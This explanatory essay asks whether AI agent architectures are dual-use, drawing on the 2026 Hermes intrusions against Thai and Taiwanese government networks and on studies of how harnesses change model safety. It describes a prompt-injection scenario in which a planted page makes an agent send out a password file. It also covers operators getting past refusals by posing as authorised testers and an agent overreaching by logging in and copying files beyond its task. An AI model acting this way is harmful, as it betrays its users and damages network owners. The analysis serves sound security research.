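# Are AI agent architectures dual-use, and what makes an agent benign or harmful?

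## What an AI agent is made of and what "dual-use" means

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People use agents to write code, sort mail, search scientific papers and look after computer systems. Malicious actors and state-associated groups also use AI tools for cyberattacks, according to security analyses by AI companies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The same open-source agent can manage one person's mail and move through a ministry's network for an intruder.

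Technologies with this double character are called "dual-use". Someone who calls an agent dual-use may be referring to its model, the software around the model, or how the whole system fits together, and may mean at least three different things by the word. So it helps to describe the agent's parts first.

### The parts of an agent

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent in the usual way, as a model plus a harness. The model chooses each next step. *Phronix* (2026) describes the model as keeping nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into its prompt, the text it receives as input. The harness, sometimes called a "scaffold", is the ordinary software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools and a loop to act in.

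Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines a harness by four requirements. It must have a loop in which the result of one step can change the next, and tools through which the model can alter something outside itself. It must also actively select what the model sees at each step and have at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. This definition excludes autocomplete in a code editor, which suggests a line and stops, and a pipeline that always runs the same three operations in the same order. Macedo does not require a particular model, sub-agents or a user interface.

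The control requirement is easy to meet. A cap on the number of tool calls is enough, and so is a rule that reruns a program's tests before the agent may declare success. An agent used by a thief could therefore satisfy Macedo's definition as easily as one used by a bank.

An agent acts through tools. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) lists the common ones: reading and writing files, running commands, searching the web and fetching pages, and starting or stopping sub-agents, which are additional agents that do part of the work. Memory usually means stored notes that the harness feeds back to the model in later sessions.

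Delegated permissions are the access that a user or organisation gives the agent by technical means, such as an account or a token (a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). They are separate from tools. A command line can send a log-in request to any server on the internet, but the request fails unless the agent has an account or a way around needing one. The user generally supplies the goal last, by typing a sentence or two.

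### One turn of the loop

A user might tell an agent with a command line and a browser to check an office network for weaknesses. The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, a description of each tool, and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text and writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs. Here it might call the command line to list the machines on the network that respond.

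The harness, not the model, runs the command. It checks the call against the agent's permissions, may ask a person to approve it, then executes it and appends the output to the text. On the next turn, the model reads that one machine is running an old version of a web server, and calls the browser to look up the manufacturer's security notices. When the text nears the maximum length the model can take in, the harness condenses it. The loop ends when the model writes its report instead of another tool call, which may take thirty turns or three hundred.

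Since the model only proposes actions, the harness or the machines beyond it must enforce any limit that has to hold regardless of what the model proposes. Everything reaches the model as text, including the administrator's request, the command's output and the page the browser fetched. The harness can label these differently, but the model still has to work out which are instructions.

### Which parts count as architecture

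*Agents' Last Exam* describes a single architecture that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw broadly share. Each has a loop, a place for standing instructions, an interface for tools, a store for memory and a way to launch sub-agents. "Architecture" here means the arrangement of these parts. Somebody then chooses the model, the tools, the instructions, the accounts the agent holds and the goal it pursues.

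In the shared design, the system prompt has slots for the agent's identity, its memory, guidance on tools, details of the machine it is running on, rules of behaviour, and skills for particular kinds of work. The slots are part of the architecture, but their contents, such as the rule "ask before deleting files", are not. People typically write these contents in configuration files, so a new owner can replace them with a text editor.

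Not all writers divide agents this way. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts the choice of model as part of the harness's configuration, whereas the Claude Code documentation that Macedo quotes treats the harness as what surrounds the model. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, use "harness" for the whole layer of prompts and software around an unchanged model, and attribute the agent's behaviour to the model and harness together. In all three usages, "harness" covers the arrangement and at least some of its contents, so evidence that a harness changes an agent's behaviour does not by itself show that the architecture does.

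Controls on an agent are hard to classify as either architecture or configuration. Macedo compared six coding agents, chosen because they were harnesses, and unsurprisingly found the core parts in all of them. They varied most in how they keep the agent in check. OpenHands runs it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. Cline asks a person before sensitive actions, Codex offers graded permission modes, and Aider records each change so that the user can undo it. A sandbox looks like architecture and the setting of a permission mode looks like configuration, but an approval step could count as either. If the code is open source, an owner can also remove the approval step. Anyone who claims that architecture does or doesn't matter to safety therefore needs to say whether they count controls as part of it.

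### Three meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" appears in a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment on weapons of mass destruction, where it describes technologies behind such weapons that also had legitimate applications. In export control, it now means having both civilian and military uses. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, quotes the European Union's 2021 regulation, which covers items, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". This definition does not imply that military use is misuse, and Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that it need not be.

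Life scientists use "dual-use" in a different sense, which *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) traces to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council on research that others could divert to cause harm. The US government's biosecurity advisers later narrowed the term, in a definition that *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* reproduces. Under that definition, research is of concern if one can reasonably anticipate that it will yield knowledge or technology that someone could directly misapply, posing a significant threat with broad potential consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Without the words "reasonably", "directly", "significant" and "broad", the definition would cover a good part of biology.

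In the loose sense, a thing is dual-use if it can help or harm. Writers can easily slip into this sense. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and influential report on AI misuse, describes dual-use technologies as those with "peaceful and military aims" and widens this in the same sentence to "beneficial and harmful ends".

The loose sense of "dual-use" excludes almost nothing. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, observes that people have always known scissors could be used to stab, and that nails, batteries and mobile phones can all go into improvised weapons. If every possible bad use counted, Forge argues, the category would be "unmanageably large". Hähnel likewise objects that lists based only on potential for harm would have to include knives and computers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control,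 that "almost all technology is dual use to some degree", even in the civil and military sense. Calling AI agents dual-use in the loose sense is therefore true but gives almost no information about them.

A useful claim has to be about degree, and there are several proposals for grading it. Forge would count an item as dual-use only if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon or a great enough threat that someone will improvise a weapon with it. The classification therefore depends on time and place. Forge gives the example of scissors, which are dual-use between the airport security screen and the baggage claim. Seumas Miller, in *Concept of Dual Use*, prefers a definition that includes large-scale harm, with or without weapons. Righetti and Boulanin consider how ready an item is for misuse and how far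 the damage could spread. They rate flight-control software for drones as a higher risk than an open-source surgical robot, which someone could use to hurt a patient, because the software takes less work to misuse and a drone can carry the harm further. Ukrainian drone makers already use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program, to build attack drones.

The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, also defined "dual-use" as a matter of degree. In the passage quoted by *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a "dual-use" model is one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to biological weapons for non-experts. Another example is powerful offensive cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The agent in the office network was essentially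 doing the discovery part for its administrator.

All these tests assess the harmful side. The simplest numerical measure, which *Dual-use decision making* takes from Miller and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid, multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. But much of that danger may exist without the item in question. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. One way to estimate it is an uplift study, which compares how people do at a task with and without the AI system.

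An estimate of an agent's marginal risk should also count its use by defenders, as an example with invented figures shows. If an intruder with today's free scanning software has a 2% chance per year of breaking into a small firm's network, and a break-in costs the firm $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. An agent that raises the intruder's chance to 6% raises the expected loss to $6,000, a marginal risk of $4,000. But if the firm's administrator runs the same agent and closes enough holes, the chance might fall to 1%, even against an intruder who also has the agent. The expected loss would then be $1,000, less than before the agent existed. A similar firm that never runs the agent would still face the extra $4,000 in expected losses. Security researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. In this example, it depends on whether the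 firm uses the agent, since the agent itself is the same in both cases.

Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, argue that calling a technology "dual-use" does not by itself settle whether a given use is right, because that depends on who is using it, for what and on whom. Hähnel sorts the possible views of dual use by whether they locate the dual character in the object's own properties, the user's intentions, or the social relations around the object. He defends the third view while keeping elements of the other two.

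An example from Forge applies fairly well to agents. A technique for spraying a bacterium that kills gypsy moths would also work for anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. Only the input differs. A technique for spraying much finer particles, though, would presumably be a different technology. The term "dual-use" doesn't specify whether the difference between a benign and a harmful agent is more like a change of input or a change of technology.

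### Four routes to harm

It also leaves out some of the ways agents do damage. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, defines the term as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, and expressly excludes unintended harms. Unintended harms are a large part of the worry about agents. The network-checking agent could cause trouble in four ways.

Misuse means that the person directing the agent intends harm, as when a thief tells it to find a way into a payroll system. An accident happens when the agent makes a mistake while carrying out its user's request. For example, it might misread an address range and probe another company's network, or send so much traffic to an old server that the server crashes.

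An agent is hijacked when an outsider plants text in a web page or file and the agent follows it as though its user had written it, a technique usually called prompt injection. The remaining route is that the agent chooses to exceed its task, without being told to by its user or an outsider. For example, a user asks for a list of weaknesses, and the agent finds a password, logs in to another machine and copies the files there to make its report more thorough.

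Accidents and overreach can look alike because both surprise the user. A rough test is whether a more competent agent would have avoided the harm. An agent that read address ranges more accurately would have avoided the first accident, but it could still have copied the files, since getting them took some skill. The test won't settle every case. For example, a user who types "do whatever it takes" blurs the line between overreach and misuse, perhaps deliberately.

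Bengio and colleagues instead divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including unreliable systems and loss of control) and wider effects on society. Hijacking fits awkwardly into that scheme because it is malicious use by the outsider who planted the text, but also a malfunction for the user, whose agent has stopped doing its job. It deserves its own category because the person who intends the harm is not the person running the agent.

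### One agent, four runs

Suppose three people run the same agent a total of four times, with the same model, harness, command line and browser. They make the same request each time, asking it to check a network for weaknesses and show how someone could get in.

(a) The network's administrator runs it on the company's own machines, from an administrator's account.

(b) A tester hired by the company runs it from outside. The tester has no account but has a signed contract that names the dates and the machines to attack.

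(c) A thief runs it with a password stolen from an employee. The company's servers accept the password, as they would from the employee.

(d) The administrator runs it again, exactly as in (a). On the fortieth turn, the agent opens a page on one of the machines. An outsider has written there that any AI system inspecting the network must send the staff password file to a certain address, and the agent sends it.

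The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines penetration testing as a simulated attack by "authorised experts or AI systems" to find and fix weaknesses, and hacking as exploiting weaknesses to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. By those definitions, (b) is a penetration test and (c) is a hack. Yet once the agent has got into the system, its record of (b) might match its record of (c) almost command for command, and (d) could look the same as (a) for thirty-nine turns. What differs between the four runs, and how much of that could anyone discover by examining the agent?

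## The argument that architecture is neutral

One possible answer is that examining the agent's architecture would reveal nothing, because all four runs used the same one. People usually put this informally, by saying that an agent is just a tool. In steps, the argument is:

1. Benign and harmful agents share the same architecture.
2. A feature that benign and harmful agents share cannot tell them apart.
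3. So something other than architecture decides whether an agent is benign or harmful.

The four runs satisfy premise 1 by assumption. Two intrusions in the summer of 2026 provide evidence on whether real agents satisfy it.

### Hermes in Thailand and Taiwan

Hermes is an open-source agent that Nous Research released in February 2026. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, people install it to manage their mail and run chores, and send it instructions over Telegram or Slack. In July 2026 the security firm Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found a server in Hong Kong whose operator had left its folders open to anyone. Their report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), describes 585 files of attack code, stolen credentials, and logs of Hermes at work in the ministry's network.

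The operator did the work that required knowledge of the ministry. Before the agent started, the operator had gained access to the network, though nobody has established how, and had planted a hidden access program on a ministry web server. The operator had also written scripts for particular internal systems and made a password list from the ministry's department abbreviations. Hermes then ran in what its makers call YOLO mode, which skips requests for human approval.

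Hermes did the repetitive work of scanning ministry machines for ways to gain administrator rights, reading the results and picking the next check. The operator also had it go through a folder of office documents and personnel records dating back to 2012. The logs don't show Hermes choosing the target or discovering a new vulnerability, and there is no evidence that any files left the network.

Hunt.io and Diachenko call the attack "largely driven by" Hermes. That seems too strong for five log files of scans and directory listings, and in late July they were still the only public source on the ministry attack. But premise 1 needs only the weaker claim that someone took a popular assistant, used a documented setting and pointed it at a ministry. Hunt.io also worked out how to recognise Hermes's control panel from outside, and a search turned up about 5,900 sightings in a month. The search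 can't distinguish people who are using Hermes to break into a ministry from anyone else who runs it.

A campaign against Taiwanese government systems in early July was larger but supports premise 1 less well. The Israeli security company Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files from it. Dream counted as many as eight agents working in parallel over four days, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. They compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed in August that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026).

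The security company Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous" in *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), which seems about right. People picked the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system, and reportedly got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as an authorised test. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, guessed passwords, ranked possible next steps and looked up other techniques when one failed. Some coverage, including SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), called the attack fully autonomous, but the ministry described a hybrid of manual operations and agent-assisted attacks, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*.

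The campaign then spread to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tenable says the agents chose when to expand, but Tom's Hardware attributes the expansion to the attackers, so it isn't clear how much people directed the later targeting.

The Taiwan operators modified a general-purpose agent. They combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source assistant, and added a scoring system that rated findings by the evidence for them and routes by their chance of success. A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that ranking hypotheses by evidence would be just as useful to an engineer tracing a fault in a power station. But this reply weakens the premise from "harmful agents have the same architecture as benign agents" to "harmful agents have an architecture that a benign agent could also have". A feature that benign agents could have, but mostly don't, can still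 help to distinguish harmful agents from benign ones.

Neither case shows that the whole agent was the same as a benign one, either. Dream could not determine which model powered the Taiwan agents, and the published accounts of the Thai intrusion don't name one. In a separate campaign in 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the operator mainly ran Hermes with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A Hermes agent that sorts mail could run on that model too, but it is unknown whether the ministry's intruder used the same model as a typical user.

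### Agents built for security work

Two intrusions can show that a harmful agent may have the same architecture as a benign one, but they are too few to show that this is typical. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reviews 274 papers on agents and security. It finds that 60 of the 113 systems built for security applications (53.1%) have directly offensive or broadly dual-use capabilities, and it concludes that the field is a "shared capability space" with no clean split between attackers and defenders.

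The figure supports premise 1 less than it seems to. It combines openly offensive systems with dual-use ones, so it doesn't show how many could be used for either offense or defense. It also counts systems by what they can do rather than by how their parts fit together.

Shahriar and colleagues find that offensive and defensive agents tend to be designed differently, which counts against the argument that architecture is neutral. Of 47 purely offensive systems, 39 plan and carry out whole tasks with little or no human intervention, compared with 5 of 35 purely defensive systems. Offensive agents mostly need memory to keep track of a long chain of steps, while defensive agents mostly use it to retrieve items from large stores of logs and alerts.

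Of these 82 systems, 44 are fully autonomous, and 39 of those (89%) are offensive. Of the 38 that keep a person more involved, 8 (21%) are offensive. If the neutrality argument were right, the two percentages should be about the same.

This comparison has limits. Many of the systems classed as "offensive" are research systems for penetration testing that run in sandboxes, so the label does not mean they are harmful. The comparison also leaves out dual-use systems, which would blur it. Shahriar and colleagues point out that an assistant and a fully autonomous agent may differ only in whether a person approves an action before it happens. In Hermes, a setting controls whether that approval is required.

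Premise 1 is true of some agents but false as a generalisation. Security agents, at least, tend to have different designs depending on which side they serve, although either side can use any particular design.

### How a shared feature can still raise the odds of harm

Premise 2 is close to a truism if it is about sorting harmful agents from benign ones. If every agent has a loop, learning that a particular agent has one doesn't change the odds that it is harmful. Learning that an agent has some feature multiplies those odds by the share of harmful agents that have the feature, divided by the share of benign agents that have it. For a universal feature, this ratio is 1. In the survey's sample, using "offensive" and "defensive" in place of "harmful" and "benign", the ratio for full autonomy is 83% divided by 14%, or nearly 6.

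But a feature that doesn't distinguish harmful users from benign ones can still increase total harm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who run a certain agent are thieves, and a new way of coordinating sub-agents doubles the number of networks each thief can break into. The number of break-ins doubles, but the feature doesn't help identify the thieves because all 1,000 copies have it. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* makes the equivalent point that a society in which guns circulate freely is different from one that strictly controls them. That can be true even if owning a gun is no evidence that someone is a murderer.

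Whether the total rises depends on what the other 990 people do with the same feature, just as the small firm's expected losses fell only if it ran the agent itself. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd, whom SecureWorld quotes on the Taiwan campaign, thinks attackers currently have the advantage, because the cost of a capable intrusion has fallen sharply while the cost of defending an organisation "hasn't moved at all". He gives no figures. Diana Kelley of Noma Security notes in the same article that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as weak passwords and leftover test functions, which defenders can find and fix first.

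Agents should make finding weaknesses cheaper for attackers and defenders alike. Shahriar and colleagues cite a trial on a network of about 8,000 machines in which an agent system called ARTEMIS cost roughly $18 an hour to run, against $60 for a human penetration tester. But fixing the weaknesses still takes staff time, and an intruder may need only one that staff haven't fixed yet. Ford's asymmetry is therefore plausible, at least for organisations that are slow to make repairs. If it is real, a shared architecture could do net harm even though it works the same way for every user.

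A tool can also influence how people use it. Tenable compared three attackers with no known connection and found that they had reached strikingly similar levels of capability. It attributes this to the free tools, including Hermes and OpenClaw, which "impose a common operational template" on whoever uses them. Three cases are thin evidence, and it isn't clear that all three attackers used the same agents. If Tenable is right, the architecture affects how intrusions go, but a template that all users share doesn't help distinguish intruders from everyone else.

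Researchers have also measured how a harness changes the behaviour of the model inside it, which is another way architecture can affect the odds of harm. Premise 2 is therefore sound as a rule for identifying harmful agents, but it doesn't show how much harm a design does across all its users.

### The philosophical dispute over neutral artefacts

Philosophers have debated a more general claim, the value-neutrality thesis, for decades. It holds that only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. Someone can use a knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person, and on this view we can morally judge those uses but not the knife. Boaz Miller writes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that most academic philosophers of technology reject the thesis, though it remains common among the public and technology developers. Sybren Heyndels says that explicit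 defences of it are hard to find.

The main argument for neutrality comes from Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Costa and Andrade argue against it in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), but call it the best defence available. Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. He argues that if objects contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining the objects, and they can't.

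Pitt applies this to the best-known opposing example, from Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses deliberately had the overpasses above the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, which kept Black residents who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt asks where in the blueprint the racism is. The drawing gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and nothing in it marks either as a moral choice.

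Other scholars have disputed whether Moses did this. Heyndels replies that it hardly matters, because a counterexample to a general thesis can be hypothetical. If someone could build a racist bridge, then bridges are not neutral by their nature.

For agents, the more useful part of Winner's essay is its distinction between values that belong to a whole type of technology and values that belong only to particular examples of it. Moses's overpasses could embody racism without overpasses in general being racist. Similarly, the system that the Taiwan operators put together, with its targets and its scoring of attack routes, could be objectionable even if a loop with tools and memory is not. The neutrality argument for agents is a claim about the type, so objectionable examples don't refute it.

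In 2014, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed the sea dike as a type of object that does carry a value. Its function of keeping out floods is hard to separate from the value it serves, which is safety from floods, whereas the good or harm a knife does is separate from its function of cutting. They add that the value has to come from the object's physical properties. A stamp that is valuable because it is rare doesn't embody a value, since rarity isn't a physical property.

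By this test, an agent's basic architecture is like the knife. The architecture's function is to carry out tasks in several steps, and whether that is good depends on the task. But some parts of an agent look more like dikes. A sandbox, for example, has little purpose besides keeping mistakes and attacks from spreading.

Boaz Miller disputes both of Pitt's steps. He argues that a value can be present without being noticeable, and may be more effective that way. Benches with armrests between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by don't notice that purpose. He also objects that Pitt's definition of a value comes close to settling the question in advance, since it is hard to see how a bridge could endorse anything. Miller instead defines a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

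Pitt also argues that an object means different things to different people. A university stadium might stand for prestige to the president and a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values it would contain. Miller answers with a comparison to money. A banknote is worth five dollars only because people share a belief about it, yet its worth is a fact and not merely one person's opinion.

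Miller offers a principle for deciding cases: an artefact embodies the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. An agent's loop does not meet the last condition, because there are many ordinary reasons to want one. This doesn't prove that the loop is neutral, since Miller presents the principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, but his reply to Pitt gives no grounds for calling the basic architecture harmful. The dispute continues in *The Ethics of Technology*, where Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess an exchange between Pitt and another philosopher, David Morrow.

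### The approval switch and the blocklist

Hermes makes a good test case because its controls vary in how permanent they are. *Security*, a page of Nous Research's documentation for the agent, describes how Hermes checks a command that the model proposes before running it. Hermes first compares the command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. By default, a second language model then assesses the risk of any command that matches. Hermes runs the command if the risk is low, refuses it if it is clearly dangerous, and asks the user if the case is uncertain. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command.

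Users can instead decide on every flagged command themselves or turn the checkpoint off. YOLO mode turns it off for a session, but a fixed blocklist still rejects a few catastrophic commands, such as those that would wipe the file system. No setting overrides the blocklist.

The published blocklist explains each entry in a column headed "Why it's hardline", so Pitt's challenge to point to the value in the blueprint is easier to meet here than with a bridge. Miller would treat the column as evidence of a value that resides in the software itself. The blocklist seems to satisfy his principle, because protecting a computer from destruction is a value-laden function, a check that no setting can bypass performs it well, and it is hard to think of another reason to build such a check.

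However, that value is the safety of the machine Hermes runs on, which in the Thai case was the intruder's own server. None of the published entries would stop an agent from reading another organisation's personnel files.

The approval prompts wouldn't have done much to protect the ministry either, because they go to whoever is running the agent, and an intruder would presumably have said yes. Turning them off saved the operator from answering each one, which may let one person attack many more networks. The prompts matter more to an ordinary user whose agent has misread a folder name or followed instructions planted in a web page, because that user would want to say no. YOLO mode also has legitimate uses, though the documentation recommends it only where the user fully trusts the commands, as with well-tested scripts in disposable environments.

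The checkpoint, a place where something can stop a command, is part of the architecture. Its setting is better treated as configuration, because a user can turn YOLO mode on and off in the middle of a session, and it would be odd to say that the agent's architecture changes each time.

A default is also configuration, since it is the setting that makers choose for people who never change it, and makers do revise it. An April copy of the *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) lists asking the user as the default, along with another mode that approved dangerous commands automatically after a delay. By August, Nous Research had made the second model's judgement the default. The blocklist is harder to classify. It looks like architecture because it is fixed in the code, but the code is open and a competent owner could delete the blocklist.

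If architecture is defined this way, premise 1 holds up better than the survey suggested, because some of the gap in autonomy between offensive and defensive agents may be due to a setting. If every control counts as architecture, two copies of Hermes with different approval settings have different architectures. Premise 1 is then false of the ministry's intruder and a cautious home user, and architecture affects safety almost by definition. The approval setting works the same way under either definition.

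### What remains of the argument

A narrower version of the argument still holds for general-purpose agents. Leaving controls aside, one cannot tell from the arrangement of parts whether a particular run is benign. This is enough to reject ideas such as treating anyone who runs Hermes as a suspect, or banning loops and sub-agents, which would also affect people who use agents to sort their mail.

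Architecture still plays a part, so the conclusion that "something else decides" is too strong if it means that architecture has no effect. Oxygen can't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't, since it was present in both, but it is still one of the causes of the fire. Similarly, the hijacked run, (d), differed from the harmless one, (a), only by a planted sentence, but the theft of the password file also depended on the harness, because a rule against sending files to unfamiliar addresses would have stopped it.

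Where the agent runs and who can see it running also matter. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude Code to find weaknesses, collect passwords and extract data with little supervision. Claude Code has the same basic loop as Hermes, but Anthropic hosted the model, noticed the activity and banned the accounts. The Hacker News says that in the Thai case no vendor was watching and there was no account to ban. That is true of Hermes, which ran on the operator's own server, but it may not be true of the model. If the operator rented the model, its provider had an account it could have closed.

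According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), technology could stop being neutral altogether if it developed preferences of its own and acted on them. For most of history, the essay says, some human has always shared the praise or blame for what a technology did. The ministry's intruder fits that pattern, but an agent that copies files nobody asked for fits it less well because no person chose the harm. This is true whether or not "preferences" is the right word for what drove the agent.

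## Whether the harness changes how safely a model behaves

A harness used by both a thief and a bank could still affect how much harm they do by changing how the model inside it behaves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and commonly test this by sending the model a question and reading its answer. Inside an agent, the model may get the same request in pieces, over many turns and along with other instructions. Researchers can measure the harness's effect by changing the harness while keeping the model the same.

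### Six models in three harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from six companies on the same questions, both directly and through three simple harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The ReAct harness runs a single agent in a loop of up to five rounds with a calculator, a notepad and a text search. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the results.

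The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and refusal. The refusal benchmark tests whether a model turns down dangerous requests without turning down harmless ones that look dangerous.

When asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. They did so 75.1% of the time in ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent harness, both within the 2-point difference that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter in practice. In map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

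Gringras calculated that the type of harness explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% includes the fall under map-reduce, but it is small because individual answers vary much more than the harness averages do. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and when about 74% are safe, the variance of single answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance among the four harness averages is about 0.0009, just under 0.5% of that. The benchmark's larger share mostly reflects differences in test difficulty. When asked directly, the models passed the bias test 91% of the time and the sycophancy test only 34% of the time.

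The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The harness's effect on the two models therefore differed by 35.6 points on the same questions.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and this could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Leaving Opus out reduces the average fall under map-reduce to 5.6 points.

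### Why map-reduce lowers the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options because each worker receives only its own sub-question. When Gringras traced the text passing through the harness, the options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to workers. The final call still received the full question with its options, but it had to choose among them using worker output that was mostly produced without them.

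To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for some models, though adding them also changed the prompt in other ways.

Part of the apparent loss of safety therefore comes from a change in the test. A separate experiment asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the safety scores differed by roughly 5 to 20 points, partly because the two forms need different scoring methods. If a model picks a biased option when its workers never saw the options, it has not necessarily become more prejudiced. But a harness that drops answer options could drop a safety instruction in the same way, so Gringras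 recommends that auditors check whether such instructions reach every worker.

The difference between Opus and Llama 4 may have a related cause. The model itself writes the sub-questions, and Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in them in 50% of cases, compared with 26% for Llama 4. Across all the models, final answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 60% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results. If the link is causal, it would explain how the same harness can help one model and hurt another, since two models told to divide up a task will divide it differently.

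Bias and sycophancy are very different from helping someone make a poison, and only 125 of the 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. On those 125, map-reduce lowered Llama 4's refusal rate from 94.4% to 83.2%, which suggests that harnesses may affect whether models help with harmful requests more than the pooled average implies.

### Harmful requests to science agents

Lee and colleagues tested directly for harmful help by putting four OpenAI models in each of five harnesses built for chemistry and biology research and sending 50 requests for harmful chemistry. They sent each request three times, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers. They counted the system as complying if any of the three answers gave harmful help. They also ran an adaptive attack, which rewords a request based on the model's earlier replies.

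| Model | Direct request, model alone | Direct request, in the five harnesses | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in the five harnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The 72% is for GPT-5.2 in a harness called DrugAgent, up from 2%. The requests were not disguised. In another harness, STELLA, the same model stayed at 2%.

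DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 worse at science as well as less safe. On a set of hard science questions, the model scored 62% alone, 28% in DrugAgent and 76% in STELLA, which improved its score the most without changing how safely it behaved. ChemToolAgent raised the score to 68% but also raised harmful compliance to 20%.

GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, seems much more robust to direct requests, but it explicitly refused only 46% of them when used alone, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2. In DrugAgent, its refusals fell to 9%, though most of its answers there were neither refusals nor harmful help by the judge's standard. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a protection as models improve.

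The adaptive attack produced increases for every model, including GPT-6-Luna, but these figures are less certain. Each request got only one adaptive search, and with 50 requests, a single success changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The GPT-5.5 baseline is also odd. Without a harness, the model gave harmful help on 26% of requests after a simple rewording but on only 2% under the adaptive attack, which should be stronger. The 2% may therefore understate how readily the model gives harmful help without a harness, which would make the harnesses look worse than they are.

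### Harnesses designed for safety

Designers can also use a harness to make a model more cautious. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) describe a system called MOSAIC in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. The model plans its next action, may write out a safety check on it, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool, which ends the run. They tested MOSAIC on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks without MOSAIC, but refused 92% and 91% respectively with it.

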